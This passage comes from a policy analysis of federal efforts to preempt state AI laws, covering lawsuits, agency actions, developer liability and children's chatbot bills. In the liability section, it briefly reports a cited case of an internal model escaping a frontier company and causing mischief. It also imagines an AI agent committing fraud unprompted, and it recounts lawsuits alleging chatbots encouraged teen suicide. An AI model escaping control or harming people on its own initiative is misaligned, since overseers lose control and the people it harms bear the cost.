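The last term matters most because SB 26-189, the replacement, passed in that session. Its start date of January 1, 2027 may have little practical effect at first. If Colorado adopted final rules on December 31, xAI could wait until January 28 to file. If the court then ruled on March 31, Weiser could never pursue violations that occurred before mid-April. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the wording of the pause does not limit it to xAI. As of November 16, the docket showed no request for an injunction.

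The administration can claim some credit for this delay, but probably not for the repeal of the original law. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues note in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that Weiser and Governor Polis had doubts about that law themselves. The repeal removed much of what the government had challenged in its complaint, including duties to monitor software and assess the risk of discrimination, so the government will need a different argument to win against SB 26-189.

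### The Minnesota case

The department's involvement in Minnesota was more limited. In May the state banned AI "nudification" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a realistic nude, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Legislators passed the ban by a combined vote of 197 to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the ban restricted speech protected by the First Amendment.

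On August 18 the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views without becoming a party. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law but took no position on whether the judge should block it, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. Going further than federal law does not in itself violate it if the federal rule only sets a minimum.

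On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban. He relied mainly on timing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*: xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed, which suggested that it did not face urgent harm. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state. The Justice Department had not asked for the injunction, and Frank did not consider whether xAI was likely to win its case, so Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, overstates the ruling by calling it a defeat for the department too. xAI appealed the same day.

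### The Commerce Department's list

Section 4 of Trump's order requires the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies the "onerous" ones. Shortly before the March 11 deadline, S&P Global Market Intelligence described the list as a road map for the task force. But the task force can act without the list because, under the order, the listed laws are only some of its possible targets.

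At a minimum, the department was to identify state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution, particularly the First Amendment. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are plausible candidates for the second group because they make developers publish safety plans, which in theory is compelled speech. But courts have long let governments require businesses to disclose factual information, as on food labels, so the federal government would have to show that safety plans are different.

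Being on the list does not affect a law's validity. A company that ignored SB 53 because Commerce had called it onerous would still owe California any penalty. The list matters because Trump tied the broadband condition and the FCC proceeding to it.

### Broadband money and other grants

In 2025, Senate Republicans tried to use the $42 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) against state AI laws. Trump revived the idea in section 5. He told Commerce to issue a notice by March 11 making states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds", to the maximum extent that federal law allows. These are funds left over after a state has paid to build its networks. A state that was allocated $500 million and needed $300 million for construction could lose the other $200 million. S&P estimated that billions of dollars were at stake nationwide.

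The legal objection is that Congress controls federal spending. Congress may attach conditions to grants, but courts require those conditions to be clearly stated and related to the purpose of the money. An agency can add only the conditions that Congress has authorized. A 2021 law on internet access created BEAD, so a state could argue that it never agreed to give up its AI laws in return for the money. The Senate's 99-1 vote in July 2025 also weakens the claim that Congress supports such a condition, although a failed proposal is weak evidence of what an earlier statute means.

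Trump anticipated part of this objection. He cited the sections of the BEAD statute that would support the condition, and ordered Commerce to explain in its notice how fragmented state AI laws threaten broadband projects and the AI applications that need fast networks. The link seems weak, because it is hard to see how a Colorado tenant's right to an explanation would affect laying fiber-optic cable in a rural county.

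Trump also told every agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants, but set no deadline. To get a grant, a state without a conflicting AI law would promise not to enact one. A state that already had one could keep it but would agree not to enforce it during the grant period. That agreement could be hard to carry out in a state like Colorado, where an elected attorney general enforces the AI law and might not consider himself bound by another department's grant terms.

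### The FCC proceeding

Section 6 is the only one of the five that could replace state rules with a federal one. Trump told the FCC's chairman to begin a proceeding on "whether to adopt" a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws. Such a standard could displace the reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The FCC's 90-day deadline starts only when Commerce identifies the onerous state laws, so a delay at Commerce also delays the FCC.

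The objection to FCC action is that Congress gave the agency authority over communications by wire and radio, such as telephone, broadcasting and cable services, but has passed no law giving it authority over AI models. The government could argue that people reach AI services through networks that the FCC regulates, but people also use those networks for online banking, and the FCC does not regulate banks. The agency also lost on a similar point in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), when a federal appeals court struck down its blanket ban on state regulation of broadband service. The FCC had tried to stop states from regulating in its place after giving up most of its own authority over the service.

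### The FTC's statement on "truthful outputs"

The FTC published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1, nearly four months late and only as a proposal. Both commissioners who voted approved it for public comment. The comment period closed on July 31, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version.

The FTC's argument, which Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out in detail, starts from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In the FTC's view, AI companies lead customers to expect output as accurate as the technology allows, so a company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal deceives them. If a state law requires that deception, a company cannot obey both the state law and the federal statute, and the federal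 statute prevails. The FTC does not count ordinary errors caused by the limits of the technology as deception.

For example, suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants. The developer finds that it marks people down for gaps in employment, which hurts women more often than men, and reduces the weight of those gaps to avoid liability under state law. On the FTC's theory, an employer who expects the original ranking would be deceived. But if the developer told the employer about the change, it would deceive nobody and could comply with both state and federal law.

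This possibility is the main weakness in the theory. Arnold & Porter notes that state duties on transparency, risk management or discrimination can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure. The FTC could respond that such duties are still an obstacle to the purposes of federal law. It has also suggested that a notice "buried in terms of service" may not be enough, which makes disclosure harder. It is unclear whether a company could satisfy the agency by stating that its system complies with anti-discrimination law.

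Colorado, again the central example, had already repealed its original rules when the FTC targeted them, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The FTC also objected that under the replacement, SB 26-189, developers might still be liable when customers use their products to discriminate. But SB 26-189 limits that liability to uses the developer intended or marketed, so the pressure to alter a general-purpose model seems modest.

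Civil liberties groups opposed the proposal. The EFF (2026), a digital rights organization, told the FTC that the agency would become an arbiter of accuracy, in violation of the First Amendment, and that it could not preempt state AI laws that Congress had not displaced. The privacy group EPIC (2026) said it was untrue that a company might break federal law by complying with state AI laws. The FTC would probably answer the First Amendment objection by saying that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the Constitution does not protect.

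Even a final FTC policy statement would not preempt any state law by itself. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The FTC would still have to persuade a judge that a particular state law requires deception.

### How state legislatures responded

States passed more AI laws after the order. Lawmakers introduced 1,539 AI bills in 2026 and enacted 280, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in Niparko (2026), *AI Regulation in 2026*. *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (The News International, 2026) reported that the Future of Privacy Forum had counted more bills by June than in the previous year.

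*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that state legislators had moved away from broad attempts to hold developers responsible for bias and were concentrating instead on chatbots used by children, AI in the workplace and the prevention of catastrophes. Trump's threats may have contributed, but Levy attributes the change to governors who vetoed or derailed broader bills because they considered them too hard on the industry. Newsom's veto of SB 1047, for instance, came in 2024, more than a year before the December order.

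## No new regulator and limits on developers' liability

The White House would stop states from regulating AI development, but it does not want a new federal agency to do so instead. In section V of the framework, it asks Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It wants Congress to rely on existing regulators "with subject matter expertise" and on "industry-led standards", meaning technical standards that companies write together and mostly follow voluntarily.

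Even without a new regulator, Congress could still set up an office that only tests models, or write duties for developers into a statute and have an existing agency enforce them. But the White House asks Congress to "support development and deployment" through the existing agencies. Kraus infers that Congress should generally not regulate AI unless the burden on industry is minimal.

The argument for regulating by sector is that the risks of an AI system depend on how people use it. Misreading an X-ray can kill a patient, so it is a far more serious error than misreading a recipe. The Food and Drug Administration already knows how to judge a diagnostic tool, and bank regulators know how to judge a lending tool. A general AI agency would have to duplicate their expertise or overrule people who know more. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation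 National Framework* endorses the recommendation and contrasts Trump's "try-first" policy with the "regulate-first" approach of Blackburn's rival draft.

### A medical AI product at the FDA

Suppose a company adapts a general-purpose model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Federal law treats software that analyzes medical images for diagnosis as a medical device, so the company would need the FDA's permission to sell it. If similar software is already on the market, the company would typically have to show that its own is at least as safe and effective. It would test the software on X-rays from real patients and send the FDA the results. Once the software was on sale, the company would have to report serious injuries, and a major change to the software could require a new review. The company could meet some of the requirements by declaring that it follows industry-led standards the FDA recognizes.

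All of this already exists, so Congress could follow the recommendation for medical products without taking any action. The weak point is the agencies' capacity. Digital Health Insights notes that the FDA, the FTC and the Department of Health and Human Services would take on more AI oversight without new legal authority or dedicated funding.

The FDA's authority also depends on the use a product is sold for. The company with the pneumonia tool must submit it to the FDA, but the developer that trained the underlying model generally doesn't have to submit the model, as long as it sells it for general use. FDA reviewers assess whether the tool finds pneumonia, and their job doesn't include assessing whether the underlying model could help a criminal break into the hospital's computers.

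### The gap around general-purpose models

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes narrow models, which work in one domain, from general-purpose ones. A narrow model can be misused in relatively few ways, so its developer can foresee most of them, and a regulator for that domain probably can too. A general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice and help plan a fraud. Its uses fall under many agencies, but no agency is responsible for how its developer trains it, tests it for dangerous abilities, or protects it from theft.

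Harm can also occur before there is a product for a sector regulator to review. Developers use their most powerful models inside their own companies, mainly to speed up AI research. Ramakrishnan mentions a recent case in which such a model escaped from a frontier company and caused mischief outside it.

Two existing agencies come closest to acting as an AI regulator. The FTC can act against a developer that lies about its safety testing, but the ban on deception does not require developers to do any testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, evaluates AI models but cannot issue binding rules.

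The gap matters more because states could not fill it either. Kraus calls the reliance on sector regulators "another shield" for development, on top of the ban on state rules. If Congress enacted only these two recommendations, a hospital's AI diagnostic tool would be a regulated product, but no regulator would have rules on how the developer built the model inside it. Congress could write such rules itself. The White House did not recommend that in March, but by September Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

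Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law is the best basis for lawsuits against developers, but considers it inadequate on its own. Someone who supports both recommendations could argue that the courts already fill the gap, because developers who fear lawsuits will be careful. But that fear can also discourage developers from investigating dangers, since a plaintiff can later use what they find as evidence against them. Ramakrishnan concludes that the country urgently needs regulation that applies before harm occurs.

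### Two limits on liability

The White House also wants to limit developers' liability. In section VII, it asks Congress to stop states from trying to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". In section I, on children, it asks Congress to avoid "open-ended liability, that could give rise to excessive litigation" in its own child-safety law.

The White House doesn't define "open-ended liability". Carson (2026), in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*, reads the phrase as opposition to a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Carson is a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. His reading is plausible because a company under a duty of care cannot know in advance exactly how much care is enough, since judges and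 juries decide that case by case. Compliance is much easier to check under a specific rule, such as one requiring a chatbot to show a crisis line number when a child mentions suicide. The R Street Institute also criticizes Blackburn's draft, which includes a duty of care for AI developers, for "open-ended liability".

Unlike a specific rule, a duty of care covers dangers legislators did not think of. A crisis-line rule, for example, does not address a chatbot that encourages a child to stop eating.

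Companies can also stretch the warning against ambiguous standards. Kraus points out that the warning is itself ambiguous, and that NetChoice, a technology trade association, had already cited it against a Tennessee bill, although the White House addressed it to Congress. EPIC complains in *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* that the child-safety proposals focus more on limiting companies' obligations than on preventing harm. That seems unfair to the section as a whole, which also proposes new duties for companies, such as age checks.

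### A fraud case under three sets of rules

Suppose a user asks a model to write 10,000 personalized emails that appear to come from a bank, and a retiree who receives one loses $40,000. The user has committed fraud, and the framework would not change the user's liability for it. But the user may be abroad or have spent the money, so the retiree sues the model's developer.

Tort law lets people sue for harm that others wrongfully cause them. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The retiree would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her loss.

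The retiree would probably fail at the first step, because courts generally recognize a duty not to injure people carelessly, but not a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a lender's negligence claim over a careless audit it had relied on, because the accountants had no special relationship with the lender. The retiree has no contract with the developer either, so the court might never consider whether the developer was careful.

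Now suppose her state has made developers liable for failing to take reasonable care in designing their models. The Vermont General Assembly's bill *H.792* (2026), as introduced, takes this approach to generative AI. If such a law covered financial losses, the retiree would no longer have to prove that a duty existed. She could argue that the developer should have blocked requests to impersonate banks, as a careful competitor would. She could still lose, for instance if the user had disguised the request as a training exercise for the bank's staff.

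The developer would argue that the state is penalizing it for the user's fraud, and the retiree would reply that she is suing over the developer's own careless design. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, calls this the unresolved question in the third-party rule, because users and designers both shape what a generative model produces. Tran expects specific duties, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have crisis protocols, to survive more easily than broad ones, such as a duty to keep monitoring how people use a model.

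The retiree's claim under the state law would probably fail. The law is broad, and its duty about how to design a model looks like regulation of AI development, another power states would lose. She could still bring the weaker claim, for ordinary negligence, if the framework preserves it.

A federal agency could still act against the developer, because the third-party rule restricts only states, but that seems unlikely under the current FTC. The law firm Proskauer (2026) notes that in December 2025 the agency set aside an order that had stopped Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating customer reviews. The FTC objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

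The answer could change if the user had physically injured the retiree, for example by asking the model how to sabotage a gas line and then causing an explosion. Courts are more willing to find a duty of care when someone is physically injured, although they often limit the liability of companies whose customers misuse ordinary products. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that a buyer has a valid license. Ramakrishnan is unsure how much liability developers should face for misuse, but calls the view that they should face none "indefensible". In the gas line case, the retiree might win under ordinary tort law, so it matters a great deal whether the framework would preserve her claim.

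### The dispute over immunity

Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the framework "would shield developers from lawsuits" and that the technology industry praised its approach to liability. Critics compare the proposal with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law under which websites are generally not liable for what their users post. Two days before the framework came out, Carson warned the Senate Commerce Committee against "broad, essentially unchangeable immunity" for an industry that Congress does not yet understand. The Institute for Family Studies published his testimony in *Learning From Section 230*.

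In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Chilson (2026) calls the comparison with Section 230 "exactly backward". He argues that Section 230 limited liability under existing legal theories, while the framework would stop state legislatures from inventing new grounds for suing developers over harm that other people cause. In his view, such laws would shift enforcement from wrongdoers to wealthy companies. He says general tort law would survive because the framework preserves generally applicable laws.

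The text gives him some support. The carve-out for general laws mentions developers as well as users, so the White House clearly expected developers to remain subject to some state law, and negligence law is very general. Proskauer also concludes that the proposal "stops short of full immunity", though the firm finds its limits unclear.

But the third-party rule contains no exception for old or general laws, and its effect depends on what "penalize" means. If the word covers only fines and criminal punishment, people can still bring private lawsuits, including under new state laws, and the rule doesn't stop most of the new claims Chilson worries about. If it also covers damages, the rule blocks the retiree's ordinary negligence claim unless the carve-out applies. The carve-out describes a state using its "police powers" to "enforce" laws, which fits a suit by an attorney general better than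 one by a retiree. Chilson's reading is probably what the White House meant, but Congress would have to put it in the statute.

Even an explicit exception for common-law claims might not protect them from preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her car had no airbag. Congress had preserved common-law claims in the auto safety statute, but the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted hers because it would have interfered with a federal regulation that deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. An AI developer could make a similar argument if Congress enacted a "minimally burdensome national standard" that deliberately left safety choices to companies.

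California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) shows how hard it can be to separate new law from old. State law already held people responsible for harm caused by their lack of ordinary care. The bill stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It creates no new duty, but it applies only to AI. Chilson's distinction therefore does not settle whether it would survive.

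Some critics overstate the third-party rule too. Engadget's *The White House proposes new AI policy framework that supersedes state laws* objects that the rule would protect companies whose models generate sexual images of children or allegedly contribute to suicides. The rule would cover the images, because a user who makes them breaks the law, but it would not cover most of the suicides. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over a chatbot's conversations with her teenage son, who killed himself. No third party had broken the law, and she argued that the chatbot itself was a defective product. The judge let the case proceed, and the companies later agreed to settle.

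The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Cooper and colleagues note that the White House says little about AI that acts without human authority. If an agent defrauded someone without being told to, the developer would have trouble attributing the fraud to a third party's unlawful conduct, because the agent is not a legal person. But Ramakrishnan finds that the victim would probably still have no negligence claim, because the loss is purely financial. To create one, a state would need a new law, which might count as regulation of AI development.

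When a human misuses a model, the protection could be wider than Section 230 in one respect. Section 230 does not protect a company for content that it helped to create. Since the model wrote the retiree's email, the developer might not qualify for Section 230, though Tran says that no court has really tested the question for AI-generated text. Under the third-party rule, protection would depend on who committed the fraud, even if the model wrote the email.

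### A shield without conditions

The best case for limiting developers' liability is historical. *Where We Are Headed Part II*, from the policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that the United States limited or eliminated liability for downstream misuse in railroads, telecommunications, electricity and the internet. An electric company does not have to compensate the victims of a counterfeiter who runs a printing press on its power, and probably few people think it should. But railroads, telecommunications and electricity also got federal commissions that could write rules for them. That history supports limiting liability better than it supports limiting it without creating a new regulator.

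Other proposals would protect developers from liability only if they met certain conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would protect companies that obtain safety certification from private bodies under government oversight. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms only if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The White House attaches no such condition to the third-party rule, so developers would get the same protection whether or not they tested their models or spent money on safeguards.

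## Children's safety, age checks and parental controls

Most of the duties the White House would place on AI companies are in section I, on children. Four of its seven recommendations call for rules on parental controls, age checks, safety features and children's data. Another is for Congress to "build on" the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law on sexual images. The last two warn against open-ended liability and against preempting states' generally applicable child protection laws.

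### The harms behind the section

Bereaved parents did much to make chatbots a child-safety issue in Congress. Megan Garcia lost her 14-year-old son, and her lawsuit against Character.AI ended in a settlement. eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* reports that she appeared at a Senate hearing in 2025, as did parents who alleged that ChatGPT had coached their 16-year-old son into suicide. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a Colorado girl who began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Kraus writes that some chatbots have had romantic conversations with minors.

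The White House asks Congress to require "features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm" but names none. The most obvious one is a message urging the user to get help. In its answer to a lawsuit by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him such advice more than 100 times. His parents allege that it also discouraged him from confiding in his mother. If both accounts are right, a law that required only a crisis message would have made little difference to him, but one that required the company to alert a parent might have helped.

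These lawsuits are poor evidence of how common the harm is, because they don't show how many suicidal teenagers chatbots have helped. The KIDS Act, a package of children's bills that the House passed in June, would order a four-year study of chatbots' risks and benefits for minors' mental health, according to *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026).

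### The Take It Down Act and COPPA

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. If a student uses an app to "undress" a classmate's photo and posts the result, the student may be prosecuted and the platform must take the picture down on request, but the act places no duty on the app's developer. Minnesota's nudification ban, which xAI is fighting in court, targets the tools used to make these images.

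Kraus considers the recommendation to build on the act mostly rhetorical, because the White House does not say what Congress should add. One possible addition is S 1837, which would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes. The Senate passed it in January, but the House had not taken it up by November 17, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

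The White House also wants Congress to "affirm that existing child privacy protections apply to AI systems". The main one, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if its service is directed at children or the company actually knows the child's age. The FTC tightened its COPPA rule in 2025. A company now needs separate parental consent before it gives a child's data to another company for targeted advertising or AI training, and it may not keep the data indefinitely. Kraus suggests that the administration might support writing some version of these changes into the statute, which would make them harder for a later FTC to undo.

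Affirming COPPA would not help teenagers, because the law covers only children under 13. Garcia's son and Adam Raine were both older than that. The law also gives younger children little protection on general-purpose chatbots, because a company that never learns a user's age can say it did not know the user was a child. An age check would remove that excuse, because COPPA applies once a company learns that a user is under 13.

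### Which services would check ages

The White House wants age-assurance requirements for AI services "likely to be accessed by minors", a phrase it does not define. The phrase is broader than COPPA's test of whether a service is directed at children. Surely it would cover ChatGPT, homework helpers and games with AI characters, but not a contract-review tool sold to law firms. It is less clear whether it would cover a coding assistant that some 17-year-olds use.

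Which chatbots a law covered would depend largely on whether Congress counted minors as a share of users or by number. If 3% of a chatbot's 100 million users were under 18, a test based on share might exempt it even though three million minors used it. McQue reports that technology companies have tried to get state chatbot rules written to exempt some of their key products.

### How age assurance works

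With parental attestation, the method the White House gives as its example, an adult states the child's age. A service might ask a new user for a birth date and, if the user is a minor, email a parent a link to click. With app-store or device signals, a parent enters the child's age once, while setting up the phone, which then sends each app only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. Age estimation software estimates a person's age from a selfie or from how they use the service. The strictest method requires the user to photograph an identity document, and often their own face so that the company can compare the two.

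| Method | Accuracy | Privacy cost | Easy way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental attestation | As good as the honesty of whoever answers | Low | Claim to be an adult, or use a second email address |
| App-store or device signal | As good as the age entered at setup | Fairly low | Use a web browser or an adult's phone |
| Age estimation from a face | Off by about three years on average | Medium; the user submits a selfie | Show an older person's face |
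| Identity document | Nearly exact if it is genuine and the user's own | High | Borrow an older sibling's document |

A 2024 evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, found that the most accurate age-estimation software was off by an average of 3.1 years on visa photographs, compared with 4.3 years for the best system a decade earlier. An error that size is serious near the age limit, because the software could easily mistake a 16-year-old for a 19-year-old. A company can compensate by passing only people the software estimates to be at least 25, but then many adults aged 18 to 24 have to show an identity document.

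ID documents are more accurate, but someone has to store or at least handle them. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled disputes over age. Many teenagers have no driver's license or passport, so a service that accepts only documents shuts out some older minors it is supposed to admit.

Attestation has no comparable error rate, because it depends on people's honesty and not on a technology. The nearest evidence comes from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which found in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had registered as adults. Most platforms set a minimum age of 13, but up to two-thirds of the 8- to 12-year-olds with their own profiles had a parent's help setting them up. So a parent's statement can be unreliable even when it really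 comes from the parent.

The phrase "such as parental attestation" is the weakest part of the recommendation on age assurance. It allows stricter methods, but a company that relied on a parent's click could cite it as proof that it had done enough. The requirements that age assurance be "commercially reasonable" and "privacy protective" also favor cheap, unintrusive checks. COPPA is stricter here because it requires companies to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person consenting is the parent. The White House may have chosen the weak example on purpose, because attestation spares adults from showing identification to use a chatbot.

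### Parental controls

Kraus reads the recommendations on age assurance and parental tools as a single plan in which a service finds out whether a user is under 18 and, if so, offers controls to a parent. The controls the White House lists are "privacy settings, screen time, content exposure, and account controls". A few days after the release, Sacks praised Apple's and Google's family accounts, which let a parent link a child's account to their own and then limit hours, filter content or approve downloads. OpenAI added linked accounts to ChatGPT in September 2025, so the largest companies already offer part of what the rule would require.

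Few families use parental controls when they are optional. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told the Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States, or about 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Parental controls also do little for teenagers whose parents are absent. If parents can read chatbot conversations, the controls could expose a teenager who asks about abuse at home.

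Parental controls have an advantage over bans because families can adjust them. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) favors parental controls and targeted safeguards. The report calls age verification and blanket bans ineffective approaches carried over from social media, and counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills that could complicate compliance.

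### Objections from child-safety groups

Child-safety groups, by contrast, worry that a federal law would do too little and still displace state laws that do more. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported in June that these groups were uncomfortable with preemption and that factions in the White House disagreed about how much preemption to seek. Josh Golin, who runs the advocacy group Fairplay, said in a statement quoted by CT Mirror that states should be able to keep passing and enforcing their own laws.

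In June, New York's legislature passed S 9051, a bill that forbids companies to offer "companion" chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The White House asks for nothing that strict. If the carve-out for "generally applicable" laws excludes those written only for AI, such a ban would have no protection from preemption, and parents in New York might get a crisis-line message instead of the ban.

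The groups also object to vague duties. A company could meet a requirement to "implement features" with a pop-up that teenagers quickly dismiss. The usual remedy is a duty of care, but the White House appears to have ruled that out by warning about open-ended liability. One critic of the House bill told Axios that without such a duty the big technology companies "will maintain the status quo".

### Objections from civil-liberties groups

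Civil-liberties groups object to age checks because a service cannot identify minors without checking everyone. The EFF made this point about the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on online platforms. In a statement quoted in IAPP's *US Senate committee approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*, it said the duty would lead companies to verify ages, and that every method requires handing over more sensitive data. KOSA's supporters reply that the bill does not require age verification. Joe Mullin, writing on Techdirt about the House's KIDS Act, which has a similar disclaimer, argued that companies facing different standards would decide that checking everyone was safest. That seems plausible for a large company with much to lose, but less so for one that can apply its teenage settings to all users.

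The second objection concerns free speech. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Liu that KOSA would let the government define constitutionally protected content as dangerous to minors (*Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, 2026). Supporters of age checks can cite a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites. The ruling is weaker support for age checks on chatbots, because minors have no constitutional right to pornography, while most of what a chatbot produces is lawful for a 15-year-old to read.

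Parental attestation largely avoids the privacy objection, but it is easy to evade. Congress could reduce this conflict between privacy and effectiveness with device signals, which reveal only an age bracket. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that House leaders excluded from the KIDS Act a bill that would require app stores to send such signals.

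### The federal bills

By mid-November 2026, Congress had sent none of the main bills on children and AI to the president. But several had advanced further than the rest of the framework's agenda, and most had support from both parties.

| Bill | Progress by mid-November 2026 | Match with the framework |
|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | Passed the House 267-117 on June 29 | Partial: chatbot safety features, but no age checks for chatbots |
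| COPPA 2.0 | Passed the Senate in March; the House put its own version in the KIDS Act | Goes further, by covering teenagers |
| CHATBOT Act | Cleared the Senate Commerce Committee on August 5 | Closest, with family accounts and parental consent |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Cleared the same committee on August 5 | Goes further on advertising and data |
| KOSA, Senate version | Cleared the same committee on August 5; blocked on the Senate floor | Conflicts with the liability warning |
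| GUARD Act | Cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 30 | Much stricter, with a ban on AI companions for minors |

The KIDS Act cleared a House committee 28-24 in March, two weeks before the framework came out, with every Democrat opposed, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). That version would have overridden state laws covering similar ground. In May, New York's Letitia James and 44 other state attorneys general warned that the bill could limit states' power to enforce stronger protections. The committee's leaders from both parties then rewrote it, and Bernard finds that the version the House passed leaves in force any state law that gives children more protection. This includes state laws written specifically for AI, so on this point the House left states more power than the White House had clearly promised.

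The bill's rules for chatbots are specific, as the White House wanted. A chatbot must tell minors that it is not a person, give them crisis-line details and suggest a break after three hours, and it may not claim to be a licensed professional. Companies also need policies against certain harms, including sexual exploitation. But Bernard notes that the House's list of harms omits several mental-health harms included in the Senate's KOSA, so the bill offers little on self-harm beyond the crisis line. The bill requires age verification only for pornography sites, and says that nothing in it requires companies to collect new information about users' ages.

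The bill's privacy provisions, a version of COPPA 2.0, go well beyond affirming current law. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they would treat 13-year-olds as children, add protections for teenagers through age 17 and cover companies that "should have known" a user's age, so a company could no longer protect itself just by not asking.

Cruz's CHATBOT Act comes closest to the White House's plan for parents. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, it would require family accounts, a parent's consent before a teenager can open an account, and the most protective settings by default. That would address the low uptake of optional controls, because a parent would have to take part at the start. A company would also have to refer a suicidal minor to crisis resources and, on a linked account, notify the parent. But even this bill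 would require companies to make "reasonable efforts" to stop chatbots from encouraging suicidal thoughts, which a company could call the kind of ambiguous standard the White House opposes.

The Youth AI Privacy Act, from Massachusetts Democrat Edward Markey, would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit the use of minors' data for training. EPIC regrets in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) that senators removed families' right to sue. Liu reports that at the same meeting Cruz wanted parents to be able to let a chatbot remember a child's conversations for longer, for example to help the child learn a language, while Cantwell thought unlimited memory too risky.

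The GUARD Act, from the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, differs most from the framework. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from his office, says the bill bans AI companions for minors and sets criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that the bill would require age verification for users of every chatbot. Parents could not choose to allow a companion, a decision the White House wants to leave to them. The committee, including its Republicans, still approved the bill unanimously six weeks after the framework came out.

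The White House moved toward stricter rules. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the administration was offering to accept KOSA and federal age verification, among other measures, if Congress blocked state AI laws. The Senate's version of KOSA includes a duty of care, which the House would not accept. Roll Call reported in October that members of each chamber treated the duty as a red line. Shortly before the October recess, Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, also blocked an attempt to pass KOSA by unanimous consent.

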